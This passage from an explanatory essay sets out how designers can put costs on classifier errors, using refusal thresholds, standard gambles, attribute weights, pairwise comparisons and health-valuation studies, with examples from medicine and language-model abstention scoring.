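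With the sliders, nobody has to think about probabilities. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* favours such scales over choices between gambles on states of health, which take longer and can bias the answers. There is also some evidence that the ratings reflect how people decide. In one case where treatment offered less benefit, a calculation from published figures still favoured it, but 25 of the 41 participants would have withheld it, even though the survey had explained the threshold rule. The participants' own slider ratings matched 31 of the 41 decisions in that case, while the calculation matched 16. Across all six cases in the study, the ratings did only slightly better than the calculation.

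Thresholds also depend on who is asked. Scarffe and colleagues list three studies that compared doctors' thresholds with patients', and all three found a significant difference. They report mixed evidence on whether age, sex and experience affect thresholds. According to *The threshold model revisited*, few doctors calculate thresholds in ordinary practice, so most experience with the method comes from research, even in the field that developed it.

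### Thresholds for many labels

The closest equivalent for an image classifier is a photograph that shows either i or j, with the system having to choose one of the two labels. If a respondent is indifferent between them when P(i) = p*, the expected costs are equal, so

c(i,j)/c(j,i) = (1 − p*)/p*

In the earlier example, calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 and the reverse costs 5. A respondent with those values would switch from "gorilla" to "person" once the chance of a person exceeded about 0.5 percent. From that threshold, the designer would learn that the respondent considers the first error 200 times as bad as the second.

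The designer would not learn how the cost of either error compares with the cost of mixing up two terriers. Each ratio involves two entries of the cost matrix that appear in no other ratio, so even answers about all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 labels would not let the designer compare the costs for one pair with those for another.

Refusal provides the missing link. Suppose that a photograph shows either i or j, and the system can either label it j or leave it unlabelled. The label has an expected cost of P(i) × c(i,j), while refusal costs r. If the respondent stops accepting the label once P(i) exceeds p*, the two must be equal at that point, so

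c(i,j) = r/p*

Thresholds express the cost of every error as a multiple of r, the cost of one refusal. A respondent who rejects the label "gorilla" once the chance of a person exceeds 0.2 percent implies that labeling a person "gorilla" costs 500r. One who rejects "person" once the chance of a gorilla exceeds 40 percent implies that the opposite error costs 2.5r. With r = 2, these costs are 1,000 and 5, as in the worked example.

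A designer could ask the question without mentioning probabilities: "How many pictures of gorillas would you leave unlabelled to prevent one picture of a person from being labelled a gorilla?" If the answer is about 500, the respondent considers the error about 500 times as bad as a refusal to label a picture. Mittman and colleagues' question about the number of patients to treat has the same form.

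When a photograph could show several things, the system should prefer label j to refusal as long as the sum of P(i)/p*(i,j) over all the other possibilities i is less than 1. Here P(i) is the probability of i, and p*(i,j) is the threshold for label j when the alternative is i. Suppose the threshold for "gorilla" is 0.002 when the alternative is a person and 0.8 when the alternative is a chimpanzee. If a photograph has a 0.001 probability of showing a person and a 0.3 probability of showing a chimpanzee, the sum is 0.001/0.002 + 0.3/0.8 = 0.875, so the system can use the label.

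### What refusal thresholds cannot supply

This method does not reduce the number of questions, because it needs one threshold for each entry in the cost matrix that is worth asking about. If respondents cannot name a threshold and have to find it through yes/no questions, the earlier screening example would take about 1,080 hours instead of 250. Decision curves do not solve this problem, because each threshold needs its own axis. With ten possible values for each of three errors, there are already 1,000 combinations to compare.

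The formula also assumes that every refusal costs the same. If refusal costs rᵢ when the photograph shows i and rⱼ when it shows j, the correct version is

c(i,j) = rᵢ + rⱼ × (1 − p*)/p*

For serious errors p* is small, so almost all of the result comes from rⱼ, the cost of refusing a picture for which the label would have been right. In the gorilla example, raising the cost of refusing a picture of a person from 2 to 10 raises the cost of the error only from 1,000 to 1,008, while doubling the cost of refusing a picture of a gorilla almost doubles the cost of the error. A designer can therefore correct most of the problem by asking how bad it is to refuse each label, which takes 1,000 answers instead of a million.

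Errors that cost less than a refusal have no threshold. In the worked example, a terrier mix-up costs 1 and a refusal costs 2, so the respondent would accept "Norfolk terrier" however likely the dog was to be a Norwich terrier. The designer learns only that the mix-up costs at most 2. That is enough to rule out refusal when the two terriers are the only possibilities, and the designer can use a threshold between the two labels to choose one. But it isn't enough to compare whole classifiers, because 1,000 terrier mix-ups could cost anything from almost nothing to 2,000.

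Thresholds for very serious errors are hard to elicit because they are tiny. A respondent who says 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 percent doubles the cost of the error, while a difference of 0.1 percentage points at 40 percent hardly changes it. People handle small probabilities badly, and asking how many refusals would be as bad as one error only replaces a very small number with a very large one. In the blood-clot survey, one physician would have treated 2,000 patients to prevent one clot and another would have treated 1,000,000. Mittman and colleagues excluded both answers as outliers, which is reasonable for a drug that can cause bleeding. In a survey about labelling people as animals, such answers might be sincere. An error that costs 10,000 in the worked example is equivalent to 5,000 refusals, so excluding the highest answers could remove the respondents who consider the error intolerable.

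### One threshold for every wrong answer

Language models also have to choose between answering and refusing. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding an instruction to each question to answer only if confidence exceeds t. A correct answer would score 1, "I don't know" would score 0 and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

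If the model has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p > t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points for t = 0.9 and 3 points for t = 0.75 (the paper gives 2, which does not fit its formula). Measured from the score for a correct answer, refusing loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points. This is the r/p* from the refusal threshold, with r = 1 and p* = 1 − t, so at t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses as many points as ten refusals.

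A test that uses one value of t penalizes every wrong answer equally, whether the question is about a film's release date or the dose of a medicine. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish between errors of different sizes. They say that penalties would ideally reflect real harms, but consider this impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They think an arbitrary threshold is good enough for fair grading as long as the instructions state it. That is sensible for test designers, but a company that offers medical advice knows its application and users, so it has less excuse for using a single threshold. It could at least set one value of t for doses and another for film trivia.

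A model given no threshold still behaves roughly as if it had one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let Google's Gemma 27B decline to answer questions and estimated that it tended to answer when its confidence was above 38.6 percent, much as Mittman and colleagues estimated thresholds for physicians. By the formula above, the model acted as if a wrong answer were only 1.6 times as bad as no answer, a ratio that few people would choose for medical advice.

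### A triage benchmark and its weights

With only a few outputs, a designer can write down the whole cost matrix, but the numbers still have to come from somewhere. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested language models on 200 invented cases of fever, based on patient records from Nigerian health centres. The models had to decide whether to treat each patient at the centre, refer the patient to a hospital that day or refer the patient immediately. The main cost matrix is:

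| Correct decision | Treat at centre | Refer today | Refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at centre | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for the company Iyawo Health, set these weights themselves. They call them "illustrative" and say that anyone using them in practice would first have to adapt them to the local health system. They do not describe any survey of doctors or patients.

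The choice of weights affects which model ranks best. Gabriel and Olawuyi report a different winner for each of three cost matrices. When a missed emergency has a weight of 50, the best policy is to refer every patient immediately, without using a model. When unnecessary referrals have a high weight, the winner is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that assigned 77 of the 100 emergency patients to same-day instead of immediate hospital referral.

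For the matrix above, they report that Llama 3.3 70B beats Claude Sonnet 4.6, with average costs of 1.86 and 1.91, but these figures don't match their error counts. Multiplying the counts by the weights gives at most 0.90 for Claude and between 0.91 and 1.00 for Llama, so Claude should have won. Their general point still holds, because Llama would come out ahead if a single weight were lowered from 5 to 1, the one for treating patients at the centre when they need referral that day.

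Thresholds are also useful for checking a matrix like this one. For a patient who either has a life-threatening illness or could safely stay at the centre, the decision with the lowest expected cost under these weights is to keep the patient there if the chance of an emergency is below 7.7 percent, refer the patient that day if it is between 7.7 and 20 percent, and refer immediately if it is higher. A doctor may have no opinion on whether the worst error should have a weight of 20 or 60, but will probably have one on whether to keep a patient with a 7 percent chance of meningitis at a village health centre. The South African doctors' threshold for treating an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis was close to zero, which suggests that many would find 7.7 percent far too high.

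## Building costs from gambles and attributes

Refusal thresholds cover one error at a time and leave out errors milder than a refusal. Decision analysts can put a cost on any outcome, however mild, by asking a more general kind of question. They can also break outcomes down into attributes, such as danger and insult, so that a few answers yield many costs.

### The standard gamble

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that ends in either the best outcome or the worst. For a photo app, the best could be a correct label and the worst could be labelling a person "gorilla". Suppose a designer wants to know the cost of mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. The questions might go like this:

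1. The respondent can have a certain terrier mix-up, or a gamble with a 99 percent chance of a correct label and a 1 percent chance that the app calls a person a gorilla. The respondent takes the mix-up.
2. The designer raises the chance of a correct label to 99.99 percent, and the respondent now prefers the gamble.
3. The designer tries values in between until the respondent has no preference, say at 99.9 percent.

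Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, give the usual scoring. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If a person is indifferent between outcome x and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome, then x has a utility of p. Costs run the other way, so

c(x) = (1 − p) × c(worst)

If calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000, the terrier mix-up costs 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, as in the earlier worked example. A refusal costs 2, so a respondent with those values would be indifferent between a refusal and a label with a 99.8 percent chance of being correct and a 0.2 percent chance of calling a person a gorilla. The refusal threshold is therefore a standard gamble in which the certain outcome is a refusal.

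Like the threshold, the gamble requires respondents to make very fine distinctions between probabilities when the costs are far apart. A designer can avoid this by using an intermediate outcome. For example, the respondent might be indifferent between a terrier mix-up and a 20 percent chance of calling a gorilla a person, and between calling a gorilla a person and a 0.5 percent chance of calling a person a gorilla. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, the same answer as before. Mistakes in the respondent's answers also multiply, so if both answers are twice as high as they should be, the cost will be four times as high as it should be.

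Health economists often use time instead of probability. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) describes a time trade-off in which a person imagines living for 10 years in poor health and then dying. The interviewer looks for the number of years in full health, t, that the person considers just as good. The value of the health state is t/10, so someone who considers 5 healthy years just as good gives it a value of 0.5. If the person would rather die at once than live in that state, the interviewer adds 10 healthy years to the start of both lives, which allows values as low as −1.

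The time trade-off involves no risk, so people don't have to judge small probabilities. But a labelling error has no duration to trade, so a designer would have to ask people to trade a number of refusals instead.

### Sixty diseases and a magic pill

Pathfinder, a program that researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began developing in 1983, helps pathologists identify about 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) describe how they gave it a utility for every pair of a true disease and a diagnosis, which amounts to a cost matrix. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks, whereas mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis is often lethal.

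All the utilities came from one person, the project's main pathologist, Bharat Nathwani. He answered as if he were the patient, because patients bear the consequences and experts have other concerns, such as embarrassment and legal liability. For serious mistakes, such as diagnosing Hodgkin's disease as mononucleosis, he imagined a magic pill that would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him, immediately and painlessly, with probability p. The value of p at which he was indifferent about taking the pill gave the cost of the mistake. This is a standard gamble with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst.

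For minor mistakes, p would have been a few millionths, so the team used money as an intermediate step. They first asked Nathwani what he would pay to avoid various small risks of death. His answers implied about $20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, the antibiotics were equivalent to 5 micromorts. The conversion works only for small risks, since someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept certain death for $10 million.

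Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, explain how they reduced the number of utilities to assess directly. Sixty diseases give 3,600 pairs of true disease and diagnosis, including the correct diagnoses. Nathwani grouped diseases that had the same treatment and prognosis, which gave 36 groups and 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. He then split many of the remaining utilities into parts, such as the harm of delaying the right treatment and the harm of unnecessary treatment. This removed more than 80 percent of the remaining direct assessments, leaving fewer than about 260.

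The whole job, including grouping and splitting, took about 60 hours, or at least 14 minutes for each direct assessment. That is more than 80 times the 10 seconds assumed in the earlier estimates. At 14 minutes each, the 999,000 error types of a 1,000-label system would take one person about 117 years.

The 60 hours produced a useful measure of quality. Heckerman and Nathwani tested two versions of the program on 53 cases. The newer version, which allows for links between the features that a pathologist observes, took about 40 more hours to build. Nathwani rated its output about one point higher on a 0-to-10 scale, but that difference doesn't show whether the extra work was worthwhile. The utilities put the improvement at about $6,000 per case for a patient with Nathwani's values, so the extra work would pay for itself after three cases. This evidence is fairly weak, since the older version's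 best diagnosis differed from the reference diagnosis in only six cases and the newer version's in three.

The utilities had less influence on Pathfinder itself. Heckerman and colleagues found that its diagnoses could change significantly when they replaced one patient's utilities with another's, so they did not let it recommend a diagnosis. Instead, it lists the probabilities of the diseases and suggests what to look for next. In an informal comparison, a crude table that penalized only confusions between benign and malignant diseases often produced suggestions similar to those from the detailed utilities.

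### Attributes and swing weights

Splitting a mistake into separate harms and adding them up is the basic idea of multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An attribute is one respect in which an outcome can be good or bad. For labelling errors, a designer might list danger, insult, expense, the number of people affected and the difficulty of correcting the label. Each error gets a score on each attribute from 0 for no harm of that kind to 1 for the worst harm of that kind that any error on the list could do. The cost of an error is the weighted sum of its scores:

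c(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ × sₖ(i,j)

Here sₖ(i,j) is the score of the error on attribute k and wₖ is the weight of that attribute.

The weights come from swing weighting. The respondent imagines an error that does no harm, then one attribute swinging from 0 to 1 while the others stay at 0. The attribute with the worst swing gets 100 points, and the respondent rates the other swings against it. *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool* (Schneider, van Hout and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of scale for health problems, where a problem with 50 points is half as important as one with 100 points.

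When people are asked simply whether danger matters more than expense, their answer depends on how much of each they have in mind. If the greatest danger on the list were a nettle sting and the greatest expense were a wasted plane ticket, expense should get the higher weight.

Suppose a respondent gives 100 points to danger (from none to a possible death), 18 to insult (from none to a racist insult), 2 to expense (from none to a few thousand dollars), 1.8 to the number of people affected (from the owner alone to thousands of strangers) and 0.2 to correction (from no effort to a label that has spread beyond the owner's control). Combining these points with the invented scores below gives a cost for each error.

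| True label → output | Danger (100) | Insult (18) | Expense (2) | People (1.8) | Correction (0.2) | Points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person → gorilla | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| gorilla → person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Norfolk → Norwich terrier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| death cap → edible mushroom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 100.1 | 5,005 |
| edible mushroom → death cap | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 |

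One more answer converts the points into costs that the designer can compare with the cost of refusal. The respondent's refusal threshold for calling a person a gorilla puts the cost of that error at 1,000, as before, so each point is worth 50. The designer can then use the table to calculate a threshold for the mushrooms without asking the respondent for one. If a picture shows either an edible mushroom or a death cap, the system should call it edible only when the chance of a death cap is below 2/5,005, or about 0.04 percent.

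The largest weight in this example is 500 times the smallest, a range that is hard to record in a survey. A slider that moves in whole points cannot record 0.2. If the respondent entered 1 instead, the cost of a terrier mix-up would be about 5, and the system would not choose between the two breeds whenever it was uncertain. A designer could avoid this by asking respondents to compare the small swings with one another first, and then to compare the largest of them with danger.

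### Insult belongs to the pair

The weights take only five answers, but scoring 999,000 error types on five attributes takes about 5 million, or nearly seven years of work at 10 seconds each. That is five times as many answers as rating every error directly would take. Attributes save work only if the scores are easier to obtain than the costs.

One shortcut is to score the labels instead of the pairs, which would take only 5,000 answers for 1,000 labels. Something like this was possible in Pathfinder because the harm of delay depends mostly on the disease the patient has, and the harm of needless treatment depends mostly on the disease the pathologist names. If each harm always depended on that one disease alone, the 36 groups would need only 36 scores for delay and 36 for treatment.

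Insult does not split like this. There is nothing insulting about the label "person", or about the label "gorilla" on a picture of a gorilla. The insult arises only when the system puts the second label on a picture of the first. No choice of scores for single labels can fix the problem as long as the designer adds them. Suppose the insult in calling i by the name j were a(i) + b(j). Then these two sums would have to be equal, because both contain the same four scores:

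- the insult in calling a person a gorilla plus the insult in calling a terrier a bridge
- the insult in calling a person a bridge plus the insult in calling a terrier a gorilla

The first sum is large, but the second is close to zero because calling a person a bridge is merely silly and mislabeling the terrier offends no one.

Multiplying the scores works better than adding them. The designer could mark whether each true label is a person, and ask how insulting each output label would be if applied to a person. The product is high for a person labelled "gorilla" and zero for a terrier labelled "gorilla". Danger could likewise be the product of how harmful the true object is and how safe the output label makes it seem. Mistaking a death cap for an edible mushroom would then get a high score, but mistaking it for another poisonous mushroom would not. This takes about 1,000 answers for insult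 and 2,000 for danger, or roughly eight hours in total.

Multiplying attribute scores will still give the wrong cost for some errors. Most people would not be insulted by the label "nurse", but a woman who is a doctor may well be. A designer would have to think of such cases and score those pairs of categories separately.

### When adding up the harms gives the wrong cost

Even with perfect scores, a weighted sum represents a person's preferences only if they meet a strict condition that decision analysts call additive independence. Braziunas and Boutilier define this as the person being indifferent between any two gambles when each level of each attribute is as likely in one gamble as in the other, however the levels are combined.

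Consider two gambles over errors that a photo app might make:

| Gamble | Half the time | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| A | a grave insult that thousands see | a harmless error that only the owner sees |
| B | a grave insult that only the owner sees | a harmless error that thousands see |

Both gambles carry a 50 percent chance of a grave insult and a 50 percent chance of a large audience. With the weights above, both have an expected cost of 9.9 points, so the respondent ought to be indifferent. But many people would surely prefer B, because an insult is worse when thousands of people see it, while a mislabelled terrier bothers hardly anyone even if thousands see it. For these people, the weighted sum is wrong because it adds the same 1.8 points for a large audience whether or not the error is offensive. A designer can use a question like this to test any two attributes before adding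 them.

When the condition fails, a generalised additive model can replace the simple sum. It keeps the addition but allows groups of attributes instead of single ones, and a group gets its own table of costs for every combination of its levels. The groups can overlap. Suppose the audience affects both how bad an insult is and how hard the label is to correct. The model then has one table for insult and audience and another for audience and correction. To find the cost of an error, the designer adds the entries from the two tables and subtracts the cost of the audience alone, which both entries include:

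cost = c(insult, audience) + c(audience, correction) − c(audience)

For example, suppose a grave insult before a large audience costs 58 points if the label is easy to correct, a harmless error before a large audience costs 4 if the label has spread, and a large audience alone costs 1.8. Calling a person a gorilla then costs 58 + 4 − 1.8 = 60.2 points, three times the simple sum.

Overlapping groups also make the questions harder to ask. The designer can move the cost of the audience from one table to the other without changing any total, so an entry has no meaning on its own. Respondents can judge the insult only if they know what to assume about the attributes that overlap with it. Braziunas and Boutilier's method fixes those attributes at a default level and omits the rest from the question. To put the separate tables on a common scale, it needs only two questions about complete outcomes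 for each group.

One paper gives the example of a rental car with 26 attributes, which allow about 62 billion combinations. Thirteen groups of at most five attributes reduce these to 378 numbers. That is still too many for a customer to supply before renting a car, and the answers in the paper's experiments came from simulated users. The method also assumes that the designer already knows which attributes belong together, and the paper calls methods for finding this out a priority for future work.

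### Three thousand health states from twenty numbers

Health economists have used sums of attributes on a large scale. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, with five levels for each, from no problems to extreme ones. The answers can describe 5⁵ = 3,125 states of health. Health services need a value for every state to compare treatments for different illnesses.

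For the English version, Devlin and colleagues interviewed 996 members of the public. Each valued 10 states by time trade-off and chose the better state in seven pairs, which makes about 10,000 trade-offs and 7,000 choices. The trade-offs covered only 86 of the 3,125 states. A statistical model then estimated 20 numbers, one for each level of each problem above "none", and subtracting the relevant five from 1 gives the value of any state. For someone with slight mobility problems, moderate problems with self-care, slight problems with usual activities, severe pain and extreme anxiety, the sum is:

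1 − (0.058 + 0.080 + 0.050 + 0.276 + 0.289) = 0.247

The numbers also show why a designer should ask people to value each level of an attribute instead of assuming the levels are evenly spaced. Going from slight to moderate pain lowers the value by only 0.021, but going from moderate to severe pain lowers it by 0.192.

England's health service never adopted these values for its official assessments. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026), an independent review criticised how some interviews were conducted and how inconsistent answers were treated, though its findings remain contested. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) therefore reports a new study with 1,200 interviews and 102 states. Each participant valued 10 states, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, for a total of about 12,000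 trade-offs. The body that assesses treatments for the health service has used the new values since 27 August 2026.

The two sets give similar values for most people. Cheng and colleagues applied both to the same 7,169 survey responses and got averages of 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the old one. Among people who called their health very bad, however, the averages were 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the old, and the worst state is worth −0.567 in the new set and −0.285 in the old. The studies differed in their methods, participants and years, so neither figure is necessarily wrong. But the sets differ most on the worst outcomes, which are the entries that matter most in a cost matrix.

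Both sets also depend on the assumption that harms add up. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the plan for the new study, acknowledges that the chosen states support only an additive model. Rowen and colleagues say that allowing for every possible interaction would require people to value an unmanageable number of states, and that they know of no evidence that such interactions are needed. Interactions may be unnecessary for health problems, but that is much less plausible for insult and audience.

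These studies asked hundreds of people because each person valued only a few states. Swing weights can give a complete set of values for a single person. Schneider and colleagues' online survey asks people to rate the levels of severity and to weight the five problems directly. In a trial with 50 participants, the survey took about seven minutes on average and produced each participant's values for all 3,125 states. These values correctly predicted 80 percent of the participants' choices between pairs of states, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The values also varied considerably between participants, which a single set for the whole country hides.

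A designer might therefore be able to get each respondent's weights for labelling errors in a few minutes. The method used in the health studies doesn't solve the problem of getting the scores, however. Patients report how much pain and anxiety their illness involves in a questionnaire, but there is no comparable source of scores for the 999,000 ways to mislabel a photograph.

### A table of 49 numbers for skin cancer

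With few enough labels, experts can write down the cost matrix directly, without using gambles or attributes. For *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer* (Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2023), three dermatologists agreed on a reward or penalty for every combination of true condition and diagnosis. With seven possible diagnoses, the table had 49 numbers.

The researchers first trained a classifier in the usual way on 10,015 images. They then trained a second model, which took the first one's output and learned to choose the diagnosis with the highest reward. On 1,511 test images, the system recognised about 136 of the 171 melanomas (79.5 percent), up from 105 (61.4 percent), mostly because it called fewer of them moles. Average accuracy across the seven diagnoses rose slightly, from 77.8 to 79.2 percent.

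The new model, trained on the table, also helped doctors. In a test, 89 dermatologists recognised 62.4 percent of melanomas on their own, 69.4 percent with the original classifier's advice and 83.9 percent with the new model's advice. They chose the best treatment in 57.4 percent of cases on their own, 61.7 percent with the original classifier's advice and 65.3 percent with the new model's.

We cannot tell from these results how much of the gain required retraining. A designer with a complete table can also apply it to the original classifier's probabilities, using the expected-cost rule. Barata and colleagues did make a similar comparison, between models trained on experts' reward tables and the original classifier with experts' thresholds for treatment. Ten experts supplied both kinds of figures, and neither method won every time:

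| Task | Likeliest diagnosis | Thresholds | Reward table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or dismiss: melanomas removed | 68.4% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Several treatments: cancers and precancers mismanaged | 21.8% | 5.2% | 13.4% |
| Patients with many moles: melanomas removed | 9.1% | 25.5% | 61.8% |

In the first task, thresholds and rewards did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In the second, thresholds did much better and needed no retraining. The third added the option of monitoring a mole, and the reward model evaluated all of a patient's moles together. It recommended removing 34 of the 55 melanomas and monitoring another 11, but it also recommended monitoring about 3,000 harmless spots (42 percent of them). Whether that is a good trade depends on how much patients mind the extra appointments. Barata and colleagues asked only doctors, and they suggest that doctors and patients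 draw up future tables together.

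## Rating single errors and comparing them in pairs

Writing down exact numbers, as the dermatologists did, is hard work. People can more easily put each error into one of a few grades, such as low, moderate and high, or say which of two errors is worse.

### Three radiologists grade 572 wrong answers

Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, tested 34 language models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Two radiologists and a final-year resident graded the potential harm of all 572 wrong options without knowing which ones the models had chosen. "High" meant that a doctor who settled on that diagnosis could plausibly cause substantial harm or a major delay. "Moderate" meant limited or reversible harm, and "low" meant the patient's care would hardly change.

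The three graders agreed little more often than they would have by chance. On average, two of them gave an option the same grade 35 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for random grading in the same overall proportions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02. The paper combines the grades by majority and reports that 72 percent of the errors were of moderate or high severity, but the graders agreed too little for the combined grades to be a good basis for setting the cost of any one error.

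The task itself may have been part of the problem. Farajiamiri and colleagues point out that the harm from a mistake depends on whether somebody catches it in time, and the raters may have made different assumptions about that. Some of the questions were also technical, with no obvious consequence for a patient.

Raters can also agree about the errors and disagree only about the grades. Imagine nine errors, numbered from mildest to worst, and three raters who all accept that order but draw the lines in different places:

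| Rater | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1–6 | 7–8 | 9 |
| Middling | 1–3 | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Strict | 1 | 2–3 | 4–9 |

Their grades match 37 percent of the time and kappa is 0.04, about as bad as in the radiology study. But asked which of two errors was worse, they would give the same answer for all 36 pairs. Kappa alone can't show whether the radiologists ranked the errors the same way, as these raters do, or had no common view of them.

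Comparisons avoid this problem, but each one takes longer. If each description is 35 words long and people read 240 words a minute, reading takes about 9 seconds for a rating and 18 for a comparison, not counting time to think. A comparison also gives at most 1 bit of information, while a choice among three grades can give up to almost 1.6 bits.

Comparisons are noisy too. In a European survey on states of health, people who saw the same pair twice in the same order gave the same answer 75 percent of the time (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015, *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*). If every answer has the same independent chance of being a slip, that chance is about 15 percent. The 75 percent figure measures how often people agree with themselves, which is usually easier than agreeing with others, so it is not directly comparable with the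 radiologists' result.

### Turning comparisons into scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to turn such answers into a scale. He assumed that a person's impression of a thing varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around a fixed value. If two errors have values far apart, nearly everyone will pick the same one as worse, and the answers will be more mixed the closer the values are. The share of people who pick each error therefore gives the distance between the two values.

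The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, which is easier to calculate by hand. Each error has a score s, and

P(a judged worse than b) = s_a / (s_a + s_b)

If a has three times the score of b, 75 percent of people should call a worse.

Suppose 100 people compare three errors from the earlier example in pairs: mixing up two terriers, calling a gorilla a person, and calling an edible mushroom a death cap. Seventy-five say the gorilla error is worse than the terrier error, and 67 say the mushroom error is worse than the gorilla error. Those two results give scores of about 1 for the terrier error, 3 for the gorilla error and 6 for the mushroom error, which predict that 86 people will call the mushroom error worse than the terrier error. Only 80 do, so no set of scores fits all three results exactly.

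Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, finds the scores at which each error's expected number of "worse" votes equals its actual number. Here the terriers received 45 such votes, the gorilla 108 and the mushroom 147, which gives fitted scores of 1, 2.6 and 4.75.

| Comparison | Votes for the first as worse | Votes expected from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla error against terrier error | 75 | 72 |
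| Mushroom error against gorilla error | 67 | 64 |
| Mushroom error against terrier error | 80 | 83 |

### Why the scores are not costs

In the earlier example, these three errors have costs of 1, 5 and 10. The scores are in the right order but have the wrong ratios, because a score depends on how often people disagree, not on how much worse they think one error is than another.

This matters most for the worst errors. Suppose the same 100 people also compare each of the three errors with calling a person a gorilla, and all of them call that error worse. It then gets all 300 votes, which the formula gives only if the error's score is infinite. The votes would be the same whether people thought it twice as bad as the mushroom error or a thousand times as bad. If one person in each comparison misclicked, the score would become finite, but its size would depend on how often people misclick.

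People can also be unanimous about a tiny difference. Everyone would presumably agree that an insult is worse if 11 people see it than if 10 do, which would again make the ratio of the scores infinite. Conversely, suppose half the respondents think that calling a death cap edible is a hundred times as bad as calling a person a gorilla, and the other half think the reverse. The two errors would get equal scores, although nobody thinks they are equally bad.

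A designer can still get costs from the scores by assuming more, for instance that each score is the cost raised to some fixed power. One known cost ratio is then enough to find the power. If the gorilla error costs 5 times as much as the terrier error, the power is 0.6, and the estimated cost of the mushroom error is about 13, not far from its true cost of 10. But the known ratio has to come from a different kind of question, and the assumption does not help with errors on which everyone agrees.

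### Asking how many

To find the ratio directly, the designer can ask whether one error of type A is worse than N errors of type B. The earlier question about how many gorilla pictures a respondent would leave unlabelled to prevent one insult is of this kind, with refusals as B. The designer can also propose a value for N and change it after each answer. The table shows how this works for a respondent who thinks that calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as a terrier mix-up.

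| Terrier mix-ups offered | Which is worse? | The ratio must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | The mix-ups | 1 and 1,024 |
| 32 | The insult | 32 and 1,024 |
| 128 | The insult | 128 and 1,024 |
| 256 | The insult | 256 and 1,024 |
| 512 | The insult | 512 and 1,024 |

As with the 20 cost bands described earlier, five answers are always enough to place a ratio between 1 and a million within a factor of two. But an early mistake can make the estimate very inaccurate. If the respondent wrongly says that 32 mix-ups are worse than the insult, the estimate can never go above 32, so it is worth repeating one or two questions later with a different number.

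The method assumes that harms add up, so that 1,000 mix-ups are 1,000 times as bad as one. This is plausible if they happen to 1,000 different users, each of whom is slightly annoyed. It's less plausible if they all happen to one user, who might give up on the app, so the designer has to specify in the question who is affected. Some respondents may also feel that no number of terrier mix-ups could be as bad as one racist insult. They would judge the insult worse every time, and the designer would learn only that the ratio is above the highest number offered. Dropping the assumption is difficult, because multiplying error counts by costs, as in the earlier comparison of two classifiers, also depends on it.

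Another worry is that people may pay little attention to the number. This bias, one of the inconsistencies in people's answers, has already caused problems in the largest surveys of this kind.

### The disability-weight surveys

The Global Burden of Disease study compares the harm done by diseases and injuries around the world. To combine illness and early death in one measure, it gives each state of health a disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death.

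In the study's 1996 version, a small group of health professionals set the weights using the person trade-off, a kind of quantity question. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, an overview of these measures, critics objected to this method in particular, and the 2010 version changed it.

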